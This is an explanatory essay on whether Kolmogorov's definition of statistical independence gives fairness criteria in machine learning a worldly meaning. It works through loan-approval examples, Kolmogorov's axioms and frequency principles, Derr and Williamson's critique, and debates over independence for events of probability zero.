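# Whether Kolmogorov's statistical independence has a worldly meaning fit for fairness criteria in machine learning

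## What is statistical independence, and how do fairness criteria use it?

In probability theory, two events are statistically independent when the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. Roughly, learning that one has happened gives no reason to revise the probability of the other. Statisticians rely on independence almost everywhere, and since around 2010 computer scientists have also used it to define fairness. Suppose a bank lends on the advice of a machine learning system, a program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict new ones. Under one common criterion, the system treats women and men fairly if its decisions are statistically independent of sex.

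The answer looks exact, because independence has a one-line definition. It is less clear what that line asserts about actual women, men and loans.

### The vocabulary of probability

An event is something that may or may not happen, such as a die landing on an odd number. Formally, it is a set of possible outcomes, here {1, 3, 5}. A∩B is the event that A and B both happen. A probability measure is a function P that assigns each event a number from 0 to 1. It assigns 1 to the set of all possible outcomes, and if events exclude each other, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The measure for a fair die gives each face 1/6, so "odd" gets 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. A loaded die has the same events but a different measure.

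A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on which outcome occurs, such as how many minutes late tomorrow's bus is. "The bus is more than ten minutes late" is then an event, and P assigns it a probability like any other event.

The conditional probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A∩B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a die, where the probability of landing 1, given that it lands odd, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The entry warns that this ratio is a technical usage and may not match what people ordinarily have in mind.

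Two events are independent when

P(A∩B) = P(A)P(B).

Two events A and B are independent when they satisfy the product formula, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If a fair die is thrown twice, a six on the first throw and a six on the second are independent, because the probability of both is 1/36, which is 1/6 × 1/6. A six on the first throw and a total of eight are not independent, because the probability of both is 1/36, slightly more than the product of their probabilities, 1/6 × 5/36. When P(B) > 0, dividing both sides of the formula by P(B) gives P(A | B) = P(A), which is closer to the intuition that conditioning on B does not change the probability of A. Two random variables are independent when the product formula holds for every pair of events about their values.

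Conditional independence is independence within a narrower set of cases. A and B are independent given C when P(A∩B | C) = P(A | C)P(B | C). Two variables can be dependent in a whole population but independent at every age. For example, taller people tend to know more words because very short people tend to be small children, but among nineteen-year-olds, height doesn't help predict vocabulary. Variables can also be independent overall but become dependent given another fact. Two dice fall independently, but given that their total is even, an odd number on one means an odd number on the other.

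### Three criteria and 1,000 loan applicants

Researchers who work on fairness in machine learning have proposed dozens of formal criteria. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, argue that there are essentially three, each of which equalises some statistic across groups of people. All three are independence statements about the same random variables. Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay a loan. Ŷ is the prediction, and the bank approves exactly those applicants for whom Ŷ = 1. A is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not unfairly depend. (The letter A thus changes its job here, from an event to a random variable. Its values a and b stand for membership of group A and group B.)

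Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 300 would repay. Group B has 400, of whom 100 would repay. We assume these repayment figures are known, although a real bank rarely learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

**Demographic parity** holds when the prediction is independent of the sensitive attribute. With two groups this comes to equal approval rates:

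P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b).

To see why, suppose both groups have approval rate r. Then r is also the overall approval rate. So the share of applicants who are in group A and get a loan is r times group A's share of applicants, which is the product formula.

Suppose the bank follows Rule 1, which approves 300 people from group A (240 of them repayers) and 200 from group B (90 of them repayers). This satisfies demographic parity because half of each group gets a loan. Of the 1,000 applicants, half are approved, 60% belong to group A, and 30% are approved members of group A, which matches the product 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Independence also holds in the other direction. Group A makes up 60% of both approvals and applicants, so knowing that someone was approved doesn't help predict their group.

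Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, report that organisations apply this criterion in fields such as human resources. They also note that a model trained only for accuracy will rarely meet it by coincidence, so somebody has to enforce it. Looser versions don't require exact equality. Barocas and colleagues describe one in which the lower approval rate must be at least 80% of the higher one. Some authors link this to the 80 percent rule in American debates about disparate impact, the legal idea that an apparently neutral practice can still burden one group too heavily. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the rule to a Californian employment commission in 1971.

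**Equalised odds** comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who were dissatisfied with demographic parity. One of their complaints was that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the true outcome. A bank that somehow knew who would repay, and lent to exactly those people, would approve 50% of group A and 25% of group B. Their own criterion holds when the prediction is independent of the sensitive attribute given the true outcome:

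P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=b), for y = 1 and y = 0.

For y = 1 this equates the groups' true positive rates, the share of repayers who get a loan. For y = 0 it equates their false positive rates, the share of defaulters who get one. (Many authors treat default as the "positive" outcome in loan prediction, which swaps the two kinds of error. Here "positive" always means repayment or approval.)

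Rule 1 fails this test. It approves 80% of repayers in group A and 90% in group B, and 20% of defaulters in group A and 37% in group B. If the bank switches to Rule 2, it approves the same 300 people from group A but only 140 from group B, of whom 80 are repayers. The true positive rate is then 0.8 and the false positive rate 0.2 in both groups, so equalised odds holds. But demographic parity no longer holds, because the approval rates are 50% in group A and 35% in group B, which are too far apart even for the 80 percent version.

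**Sufficiency** turns the conditioning round. It holds when the true outcome is independent of the sensitive attribute given the prediction:

P(Y=1 | Ŷ=ŷ, A=a) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=ŷ, A=b), for ŷ = 1 and ŷ = 0.

A decision then carries the same information about repayment in both groups. Rule 2 does not satisfy sufficiency, because 80% of approved applicants in group A repay, compared with 57% in group B. A third rule, Rule 3, does satisfy it. Rule 3 approves 360 people from group A, of whom 252 repay, and 40 from group B, of whom 28 repay. In both groups, 70% of approved applicants repay and 20% of refused applicants would have repaid. Rule 3 also approves 60% of group A and 10% of group B.

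| | Rule 1 (A / B) | Rule 2 (A / B) | Rule 3 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 / 200 | 300 / 140 | 360 / 40 |
| Approval rate | 50% / 50% | 50% / 35% | 60% / 10% |
| True positive rate | 80% / 90% | 80% / 80% | 84% / 28% |
| False positive rate | 20% / 37% | 20% / 20% | 36% / 4% |
| Repayers among the approved | 80% / 45% | 80% / 57% | 70% / 70% |
| Repayers among the refused | 20% / 5% | 20% / 8% | 20% / 20% |
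| Criterion that holds | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Sufficiency |

Rule 3 meets sufficiency, the criterion that ordinary training tends to produce even when no one aims for it. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict incomes from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, without a fairness constraint. A given score meant nearly the same thing in each of the three largest racial groups. No rule in the table meets two criteria at once, which is normal when groups differ in how often they repay.

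Demographic parity is also called statistical parity or "independence", and equalised odds is also called separation or equality of odds.

### What does P stand for?

A bank cannot ensure demographic parity by deleting the sensitive attribute from its data, because other features carry the same information, usually a little each. Barocas and colleagues mention that, when they wrote, visits to pinterest.com were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. A browsing history contains many such features, and together they can identify a person's gender fairly accurately. This is one reason the criteria apply to a system's decisions, regardless of its inputs.

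Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this kind oblivious. An auditor can tell whether any of the three holds from the joint distribution of Y, Ŷ and A alone, that is, from the probability of each combination of outcome, prediction and group. If each variable has two values, there are eight combinations. The auditor doesn't need to know anything else about the applicants or how the program works.

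But what is it a distribution of? The loan example hid the question, because every probability in it was a count of known people divided by a total. The published criteria have P where the example has counts, and P could be at least four things:

- The share of these 1,000 applicants. Rule 1 then satisfies demographic parity, and anyone with the bank's records and a calculator can confirm it.
- The share of future applicants. The claim is now that Rule 1 will approve the two groups at equal rates among, say, next year's applicants. It could be false even though this year's rates were exactly 50%.
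- A hypothetical distribution that generates applicants. Rates of 52% and 48% in the records would then be compatible with independence, and equal rates would be compatible with dependence.
- Somebody's degrees of belief. Independence would mean that a loan officer, on hearing which group an applicant belongs to, becomes neither more nor less confident that the bank will approve her.

Theoretical work mostly uses the hypothetical distribution, as del Barrio and colleagues do explicitly. They assume the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed, meaning separate draws from a single distribution) and call that distribution unknown. They distinguish it from the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observations the weight 1/n, and define their fairness criteria on the unknown one. They therefore use independence both as an assumption about how the data arose and as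 the definition of fairness. Hardt and colleagues assume that the joint distribution is known, reasoning that samples suffice to estimate a handful of numbers very accurately when the outcomes and groups are reasonably well balanced. This simplification about estimation is sensible for their purposes, but it doesn't address what there is to estimate.

Barocas and colleagues are more explicit, calling the step from a living population to a probability distribution "a significant shift in perspective". They describe a distribution as something like a fixed table, with one row for each kind of individual and a weight attached to each row. Drawing rows from the table never changes it. Populations do change, sometimes because of the predictions themselves. For example, a college that predicts which students will drop out may then help those students, who stay as a result. Barocas and colleagues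 acknowledge this but still use the fixed table in their chapter, as nearly everyone does.

In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (2024; preprint 2022), Rabanus Derr and Robert C. Williamson argue that the field treats the meaning of statistical independence as obvious, and so leaves largely unexamined both what independence means and which groups a system ought to be fair to. The standard definition comes from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, which he presented as pure mathematics. Derr and Williamson instead use an older theory by Richard von Mises that starts from data and builds probability from there. They contend that, in the terms of this theory, choosing the groups for a fairness criterion is the same kind of choice as deciding what to count as random, and that neither choice has a universally right answer.

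### What a reading of independence has to supply

Their proposal is one of several interpretations. Comparing them requires some idea of what fairness criteria require of an interpretation, and there are three questions to ask.

If a bank reports that its decisions are independent of sex, some facts ought to make the report true or false. People seldom ask what those facts are for everyday claims such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the question that interpretations of probability exist to answer. If the report is about a count of 1,000 applicants, the facts are the bank's decisions about those applicants. If it is about the hypothetical distribution, it is not obvious what in the world that distribution corresponds to, because the applicants applied when they needed money and nobody drew them from anything.

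A reading of independence is useful for fairness criteria only if data can count for or against a claim that independence holds. Some readings might refer to real facts that no one could ever get evidence about. The evidence need not be conclusive. A hundred tosses do not settle whether a coin is fair, but they do provide evidence for or against it. If no record of decisions, however long, could count against the bank's report, the report is of no use to a regulator or to an applicant who suspects that the bank turned her down because of her sex.

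A reading of independence must also track what people object to as unfair. This demand comes from ethics and politics, and a reading could fail it while passing the other two tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides complaints into comparative ones, about how one person or group fares beside another, and non-comparative ones, such as that a system is inaccurate or obscure. Independence can at best capture comparative complaints. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news website ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS answered that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. In the terms above, ProPublica objected to a failure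 of equalised odds, and the defenders appealed to something close to sufficiency. Both sides were arguing about what had happened to actual defendants. If P had stood for the beliefs of the program's designers, independence could have been true and testable by interview, yet irrelevant to the dispute.

A failure on this last count can come from the criterion itself rather than from the reading of P. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that selects applicants from one group with care and applicants from another carelessly, hiring both at the same rate. The carelessly chosen hires then do worse at the job, and their group acquires a bad track record. Demographic parity holds whether P stands for this year's applicants or for a long run of them, but the second group still has a grievance. Individuals can also have a grievance when a criterion is met, because statistical criteria offer guarantees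 only to the "average" member of a group, as Carey and Wu (2022) point out in *The Fairness Field Guide*. For example, Rule 2 refuses loans to 20 repayers in group B, and equalised odds guarantees only that group A's repayers were refused at the same rate.

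## What did Kolmogorov define, and what did he leave open?

Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933 in a short German monograph, translated into English in 1950 as *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*. In the preface, he says he wants to give the basic concepts of probability their natural place in modern mathematics. Measure theory, which generalizes length, area and volume, made this possible. The probability of an event behaves much like the area of a region, since both add up over parts that don't overlap.

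### The axioms

Kolmogorov starts with a set E of possible outcomes and a collection of subsets of E, which he calls random events. His first two axioms require the collection to contain E and the union, overlap and difference of any two events. The next three require P, which assigns a number to each event, to be a probability measure, meaning that it is never negative, equals 1 for E, and is additive over events that exclude each other. A sixth axiom matters only when there are infinitely many events.

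Kolmogorov shows that his five axioms are consistent and adds that they are not complete, because different problems call for different probability measures. For a finite set of outcomes, any assignment of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 satisfies the axioms. This includes the probabilities for a fair die and those for a die that always lands on four, so the axioms alone cannot determine which probabilities describe an actual die.

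Kolmogorov wanted to develop probability "in exactly the same way as Geometry and Algebra", so the mathematics depends on the axioms and not on what the elements of E are. Like any axiomatic theory, this one has "an unlimited number of concrete interpretations". Richard von Mises and Sergei Bernstein had built systems that derive probability from other concepts in order, as Kolmogorov put it, to tie the mathematics closely to experience, but he preferred simplicity.

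Shafer and Vovk (2003) argue in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (the last word is short for the monograph's German title) that Kolmogorov understood chance in the concrete sense as a matter of frequencies. By further interpretations he meant things like areas and volumes, which obey the same axioms without being probabilities. Modern readers may instead take his remark about interpretations as neutral between, say, frequencies and degrees of belief. By 1939 the philosopher Ernest Nagel was already treating the axioms as pure mathematics and listing nine possible interpretations of probability.

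### Two pages on experience

Kolmogorov did say how to apply his axioms, in a two-page section that he tells purely mathematical readers they may skip. It begins with a system of conditions that can recur any number of times, such as somebody tossing a coin twice. Each time the conditions occur, one of the outcomes in E results. "Under certain conditions, which we shall not discuss here", an event A then has a number P(A) with two properties:

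- **Principle A.** If the conditions recur a large number of times, n, and A happens m times, one can be practically certain that m/n will differ only slightly from P(A).
- **Principle B.** If P(A) is very small, one can be practically certain that A will not happen when the conditions occur just once.

Kolmogorov argues for the first five axioms from Principle A. A share m/n is never negative. E happens every time, so its share is n/n = 1. If A and B never happen together, the number of times either happens is the sum of their separate counts. Frequencies obey these rules and probabilities lie close to frequencies, so it seems appropriate to impose the rules on P as well. He offers no such argument for the sixth axiom, and says it is "almost impossible to elucidate its empirical meaning", because we can only observe finitely many events.

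In a footnote Kolmogorov credits von Mises with much of this. In *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Shafer and Vovk (2006) identify what he took from von Mises. Principle A is a finite version of von Mises' axiom that a probability is the limit of a relative frequency in an endless sequence. Principle B is older. Historians call it Cournot's principle, after Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who held in 1843 that probability theory bears on reality only if we treat events of vanishingly small probability as impossible. Kolmogorov did not adopt the endless sequence itself. In a 1939 letter to the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, he explained that only a finite version would reflect experience truthfully, but that it was impossible to make one mathematically rigorous.

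Kolmogorov's French predecessors Émile Borel and Paul Lévy had argued that Principle B was enough by itself. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, asks why Kolmogorov wanted both. The usual derivation of Principle A from Principle B goes through the law of large numbers. If ε is some small margin, the probability that m/n misses P(A) by more than ε is at most

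P(A)(1 − P(A)) / (nε²) ≤ 1 / (4nε²).

With 10,000 repetitions and a margin of 0.05, this is at most 1/100, and more repetitions make it as small as we like. By Principle B, the large miss will then not happen, which gives us Principle A. But the inequality requires a probability measure for the whole series of n repetitions, and the derivation gets one by multiplying P by itself n times, which assumes that the repetitions are independent. Anyone who gives probability its meaning through Principle B alone therefore needs independence before they can derive anything about frequencies. Kolmogorov states both principles three sections before he defines independence.

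Vovk considers several explanations, including that Kolmogorov did not want to assume independent repetitions. Vovk finds it most convincing that Principle A offers a way, at least in principle, to measure a probability, and that Kolmogorov needed this to motivate his axioms. In a letter of October 1932, Kolmogorov still planned to call the section "Empirical justification of the axioms".

Kolmogorov remarked that an event of probability zero may still turn up in a long enough series of trials. If the number of trials is fixed beforehand, his first five axioms give probability zero to the event turning up in any of them, since a finite sum of zeros is zero. Vovk's main mathematical finding is that if the series has no fixed end, those axioms allow a measure on which the event has probability zero in every trial but probability one of turning up eventually. The remark is therefore compatible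 with the five axioms for which Kolmogorov claimed an empirical basis, but the sixth, for which he claimed none, rules such measures out.

### Independence of experiments and of events

Kolmogorov introduces independence by asking why probability theory is a subject of its own. Mathematically, it is a special case of measure theory in which the total size is 1, and that restriction creates no new difficulties. He answers that independence has given the theory its "peculiar stamp". Most of the classical work, from Laplace to von Mises, was about series of independent random variables, and later authors who dropped full independence had to replace it with some weaker condition to get significant results.

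Kolmogorov then names two important problems in the philosophy of the natural sciences. One is the familiar question of what probability is. The other is to state the premises on which we may "regard any given real events as independent". He says this second question is beyond the scope of his book.

His definition applies to experiments first. An "experiment", in his technical sense, is a way of dividing E into parts that do not overlap and that together cover it. Carrying out the experiment means finding out which part contains the actual outcome. Suppose one experiment has the possible results A₁, A₂ and so on, and another has B₁, B₂ and so on. They are independent when

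P(Aᵢ∩Bⱼ) = P(Aᵢ)P(Bⱼ) for every i and j.

For two throws of a die, E consists of 36 pairs of numbers. The first throw divides the pairs into six parts and the second into six different parts, which makes 36 equations. By Kolmogorov's count, 25 are enough, and the others follow from them. With more than two experiments, the probability of every combination of results, one from each experiment, must equal the product of the separate probabilities.

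Independence of events is a special case of independence of experiments. Any event A defines an experiment with two results, that A happens and that it doesn't. Two events are independent when their two-result experiments are independent. This condition consists of four equations, but three follow from the fourth, the product formula.

Demographic parity fits the definition for experiments exactly. One experiment divides the applicants by the sensitive attribute, and the other by the bank's decision.

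Kolmogorov also warns that events can be independent in pairs without being independent together, and gives an example from Bernstein. Outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 each have probability 1/4, and the three events are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Each event has probability 1/2 and each pair occurs together with probability 1/4, so every pair satisfies the product formula. But all three events also occur together with probability 1/4, whereas full independence would require 1/8.

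A bank's decisions can be independent of sex and independent of ethnic group even when the two attributes together determine every decision. Suppose that women and men from two ethnic groups apply in equal numbers, and that the bank approves every woman from the first group, every man from the second, and nobody else. The approval rate is then 50% for women, for men, and for each ethnic group, so an auditor who checked the two attributes one at a time would find no disparity.

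None of these definitions uses conditional probability. Kolmogorov points this out and explains that he wanted to present independence "in a purely mathematical manner", although its applications generally depend on conditional probabilities. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal approval rates across groups, and each group's rate is a conditional probability.

### A die and two bank branches

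Derr and Williamson object that this definition lacks semantics: it does not specify what independence is in the world. They write that fairness criteria fail, and even do harm, because people who debate them assume a shared meaning of independence that the standard theory does not supply. They illustrate this with an imagined hiring algorithm for Kenya's public service, where everyone involved would rely on their own intuition. The example is a reason for concern, but a real dispute that went wrong in this way would be stronger evidence. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, both sides were counting actual defendants, and they disagreed about which rates should be equal.

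Their argument for the charge itself uses one throw of a die. Let A be the event that it shows one or two, and B the event that it shows two or three. Whether A and B are independent depends on the die:

| Die | P(A) | P(B) | P(A)P(B) | P(A∩B) | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/6 | No |
| Two and three have probability 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| One, two and three have 1/4 each, the rest 1/12 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes |

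The second die is Derr and Williamson's. It is not an ideal example, because it makes B certain, and a certain event is independent of every event. With the third die, neither A nor B is certain or impossible, and the product formula still holds. But if just one percentage point of probability moves from face one to face two of the third die, P(A∩B) becomes 0.26 and P(A)P(B) becomes 0.255, so A and B are no longer independent.

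The events are the same sets of faces in all three rows, and only the measure differs. Independence is a relation among two events and a probability measure, so "A and B are independent" is neither true nor false until we specify the measure. Writers usually leave it out because they have one in mind.

In fairness the omission can hide something that people care about. Suppose a bank has two branches, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and approves them as follows:

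| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Branch 2 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Both branches | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Branch 1 violates demographic parity in favour of group A, and branch 2 violates it in favour of group B. Parity holds exactly in the pooled data, because half of the 400 applicants belong to group A, half get a loan, and a quarter are group A applicants who get a loan. The bank can therefore truthfully tell a group B applicant at branch 1 that its decisions overall are independent of the sensitive attribute, even though the decisions at her branch are not.

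The pooled result also depends on how many people apply at each branch. Suppose that branch 1 has three times as many applicants next year, 300 from each group, and that both branches keep their approval rates. The bank as a whole then approves 65% of group A and 55% of group B. Parity disappears, although neither branch treats anybody differently from before. If the number of applicants triples at branch 2 instead, the bank approves 35% of group A and 45% of group B.

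The probabilities in this example clearly meant shares of real applicants, yet whether parity held still depended on which applicants we counted. Anyone who uses the product formula therefore has to decide both what kind of thing P measures and which P to use. The examples of the die and the branches concern the second decision. They show that independence varies with the measure, but not that it has no meaning. The three dice in fact differ physically, in a way anyone could discover by throwing them.

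### How far the charge holds

Derr and Williamson support their charge with an older idea of independence. Abraham de Moivre wrote in the eighteenth century that two events are independent when they have "no connexion" with each other and the happening of one "neither forwards nor obstructs" the happening of the other. On the third die, A and B are connected, since they share a face and a single throw decides both. But learning that B has happened leaves the probability of A at 1/2. The product formula captures the second half of de Moivre's description, if we take that half to be about rates, but not the first. Similarly, in the pooled bank, approval rates differ by group within each branch, but the differences cancel when the branches are combined. Someone who takes "independent of sex" to mean that sex had nothing to do with the decision reads too much into the formula. Derr and Williamson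 are right to worry about such misunderstandings, but the formula still has a meaning here, though a weaker one than the word "independent" suggests.

They themselves take another lesson from de Moivre, that independence belongs to the processes by which things happen, such as the loading and throwing of a die, and not to the numbers that come up. They find the same complaint in a von Mises textbook published in 1964. He objected to Kolmogorov's definition there, arguing that independence between single events has no interpretation because the concept applies only to events that keep recurring. His own definition relates whole sequences of observations. They also cite a similar argument in a 2006 note by von Collani, and conclude that the formula has no link to the world until somebody says what probability means and why we use it.

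Part of this overlooks the fact that Kolmogorov defined independence for experiments, with events as a special case. That only partly answers von Mises, because Kolmogorov's "experiments" are ways of dividing up a single set of outcomes, and the definition doesn't involve repetition. Repetition comes in with his two pages on experience. Under Principle A and the product formula, the independence of A and B means roughly that if the conditions recur many times, the share of occasions on which both events happen will be close to the product of their separate shares. In 1,200 throws of the third die we should expect A about 600 times, B about 600 times and both about 300 times, as independence requires. With a fair die we should expect about 400, 400 and 200, whereas independence would require both to happen about 133 times. On Kolmogorov's account, therefore, the independence of two events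 in one throw has consequences for a long series of throws.

Any table of counts obeys the first five axioms, because they are simple arithmetic about shares, but the product formula for independence holds for only some tables. Independence can therefore be tested against the record, as a fairness criterion must be.

Derr and Williamson accept that Kolmogorov's formula can describe something real. If a person's degrees of belief obey his rules, the formula describes what it is for her belief about one event to be independent of her belief about another. They object that the formula is not tied to any particular interpretation. But Kolmogorov said this on his first page, and it is true of every axiomatic theory. A surveyor can't learn from the axioms of geometry which things in a field are straight lines, yet her measurements still mean something. Derr and Williamson add that Kolmogorov himself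 questioned whether his axioms describe the world reasonably. The doubts he raises concern the sixth axiom and the infinite collections of events that go with it. He supported the other five with the argument from frequencies.

So the charge is correct about the definition alone, but Kolmogorov did offer an interpretation. The charge applies more strongly to the people who later used his work. Cramér repeated the two principles in a 1946 textbook, but Shafer and Vovk know of no other textbook or philosophical discussion that did. Joseph Doob, who extended the mathematics to random processes in continuous time, said in a 1941 debate with von Mises that he would leave the meaning of probability statements to those who use them in the real world.

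The two pages tie every probability to a system of conditions, but Kolmogorov gives no advice on how to choose one. For a bank, "somebody applies to branch 1" is a different system from "somebody applies to the bank", and each has its own P, so the puzzle of the two branches becomes a choice between conditions. Kolmogorov also requires conditions that can recur any number of times. Coin tosses come close to this, but loan applications arrive in an economy that changes from year to year, and the bank gets only one history of them. Shafer and Vovk think this kind of difficulty, which arises whenever a process runs only once, is an important reason his philosophy never became as popular as his axioms.

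Kolmogorov does not say how many repetitions count as "large" or how small a difference counts as "slight". He does caution that we may be practically certain of each of many statements without being practically certain that all of them are true. A regulator who compares groups' approval rates within each of 500 branches should therefore expect a few sizeable gaps, even if every branch satisfies parity in the long run.

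Kolmogorov left the question of what justifies regarding real events as independent outside the scope of his book. This question affects some fairness research more than others. Researchers who treat their data as independent draws need such a justification, because they assume independence before they look at any results. An auditor checking for demographic parity need not assume that decisions are independent of sex, because she is testing whether they are. But if she wants to draw conclusions about future applicants from this year's, she will usually need some assumption about how the applicants relate to each other, and then she faces Kolmogorov's question too.

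Kolmogorov kept returning to how probability applies to the world. Porter (2014), in *Kolmogorov on the role of randomness in probability theory*, argues that randomness plays a significantly different role in Kolmogorov's answer than in von Mises'. Vovk and Shafer (2003) divide his work on foundations into three stages: the axioms of 1933, a frequentist theory in 1963, and from 1965 a theory of randomness based on algorithms, in which, roughly, a sequence is random if no much shorter description can produce it. In 1963 he complained that the mathematical success of his axioms had led many mathematicians to lose interest in how probability theory can be applied. Vovk reports that in the preface to the monograph's second Russian edition, published in 1974, Kolmogorov pointed out a fundamental limitation of the two pages on experience and referred readers to his newer approach in papers from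 the 1960s.

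## What does the product formula say about events of probability zero or one?

An event of probability zero or one is independent of every event. If P(B) = 0, then A∩B also has probability 0, so both sides of the product formula are 0. If P(B) = 1, as with Derr and Williamson's loaded die, the part of A outside B has probability 0, so P(A∩B) = P(A) = P(A) × 1.

Textbooks tend to regard this as a convenience. Mathigon, an online mathematics course, derives the product formula from P(A | B) = P(A), then adopts it as the definition because it is symmetric and doesn't require either event to have positive probability. In *Declarations of independence*, the philosophers Fitelson and Hájek (2014) consider it a serious mistake and conclude that probability theory needs different axioms. The dispute is relevant to bank loans because, if a model treats age as a continuous quantity, being exactly some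 particular age usually has probability zero.

### Events that are independent of themselves

If A and B are the same event, the product formula becomes P(A) = P(A)², which is true only when P(A) is 0 or 1. So every event with one of these probabilities is independent of itself. Fitelson and Hájek find this absurd, because nothing could be better evidence that an event has happened than the event itself. They are willing to make an exception for probability 1, since learning that such an event has happened cannot raise its probability. But if an event of probability 0 happens, its probability rises from 0 to 1, the largest change possible.

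The oddity matters because possible events can also have probability zero. If we pick a point at random between 0 and 1, each point has probability zero, yet we must pick one of them. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves that any probability measure on an uncountable set, meaning one with too many members to list, such as the points on a line, gives probability zero to uncountably many events that exclude each other. At most two such events can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability.

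### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a machine makes coins with different biases, where a coin's bias is its chance of landing heads. The biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a coin we know nothing else about has probability 1/2 of landing heads. The probability that its bias is exactly 0.9 is zero. If we somehow learned that its bias was exactly 0.9, we should expect heads with probability 0.9, so the bias seems highly relevant to the toss. This is Fitelson and Hájek's example, and it separates several conditions that textbooks often present as equivalent. Let A be heads and B be a bias of exactly 0.9:

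| Condition for independence | Result for the coin |
|---|---|
| P(A∩B) = P(A)P(B) | 0 = 0, so independent |
| P(B given A) = P(B) | 0 = 0, so independent |
| P(B given A) = P(B given not-A) | 0 = 0, so independent |
| P(A given B) = P(A) | Left side undefined (0/0) |
| P(A given B) = P(A given not-B) | Left side undefined (0/0) |

None of the five gives the answer we want, which is that heads depends on the bias.

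The problem disappears if we replace the exact value with a range. A bias between 0.89 and 0.91 has probability 0.02, and the probability of both such a bias and heads is 0.018. The product formula would require 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so the events are dependent. However narrow we make the range around 0.9, the joint probability is 1.8 times the product. The joint probability and the product both become zero only when the range shrinks to a point.

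### Conditional probability as the starting point

Fitelson and Hájek's remedy is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. They turn to Karl Popper, who took conditional probability as the basic notion. A Popper function Pr(A, B) gives a probability of A given B for every pair of events, even when B has probability zero. Its axioms require, among other things, that Pr(A, A) = 1 and that

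Pr(A∩B, C) = Pr(A, B∩C) × Pr(B, C).

The ordinary probability of A is Pr(A, E), where E is the set of all outcomes. If we substitute E for C, the equation gives the usual ratio for Pr(A, B) whenever B has positive probability. When B has probability zero, the equation becomes 0 = Pr(A, B) × 0, which is true whatever Pr(A, B) is. So under this theory we can say that heads has probability 0.9 given a bias of 0.9, but we need some other reason for choosing that number, which in this case is the meaning of "bias".

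Fitelson and Hájek offer two definitions of "A is independent of B" and do not choose between them. The first requires Pr(A, B) = Pr(A, E), so learning B does not change the probability of A. The second is stricter and requires Pr(A, B) = Pr(A, not-B). Each definition implies the product formula but does not follow from it.

Under both definitions, A can be independent of B while B depends on A. Suppose a point is picked at random between 0 and 1. A is the event that the point is exactly 1/2, and B is the event that it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The probability of A is 0 whether or not B happens, so A is independent of B. But B has probability 1 given A and 1/2 otherwise, so B depends on A. Fitelson and Hájek accept this asymmetry and point out that causal dependence is asymmetric too. For example, your survival depends on how the air molecules around you are distributed, but their distribution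 doesn't depend on your survival.

Popper himself wanted a symmetric relation. Miller (2018) reports in *Independence (Probabilistic) and Independence (Logical)* that Popper published a definition in 1994 that applies the stricter condition four times: to A given B, to not-A given B, to B given A, and to not-B given A. Nothing is then independent of itself or of its own negation. Miller prefers this definition to either of Fitelson and Hájek's proposals and regrets that they overlooked it. But he also gives a counterexample. If a point is picked at random between 0 and 1, "the point is exactly 1" counts as independent of "the point is not 0" under Popper's definition, although the first guarantees the second.

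### Kolmogorov's conditional distributions

Kolmogorov knew that the ratio is undefined when the condition has probability zero, and his monograph contains a more general theory. In it, we condition on a variable, such as the coin's bias, instead of a single event. We look for a function f, where f(b) is the probability of heads given bias b, whose average over any range of biases equals the probability of heads given that range. The function f(b) = b meets this condition. Kolmogorov's defenders argue that we can use such functions to state the stronger kind of independence that Fitelson and Hájek want. In this sense, heads is independent of a bias of b if f(b) equals the overall probability of heads, which is true only at b = 1/2. The product formula then remains as a slightly weaker notion that serves a different purpose.

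Fitelson and Hájek anticipated part of this. They object that the product formula doesn't contain conditional probabilities, so a better theory of conditional probability cannot repair it. They also cite results showing that, in some of Kolmogorov's conditional distributions, an event of probability zero has probability zero given itself. The first objection is right about single events. But for random variables the formula has to hold for ranges too, and it fails for the range from 0.89 to 0.91. So the toss and the bias are dependent under Kolmogorov's definition. Two variables are independent under it exactly when the conditional distribution of one is the same at almost every value of the other, where "almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.

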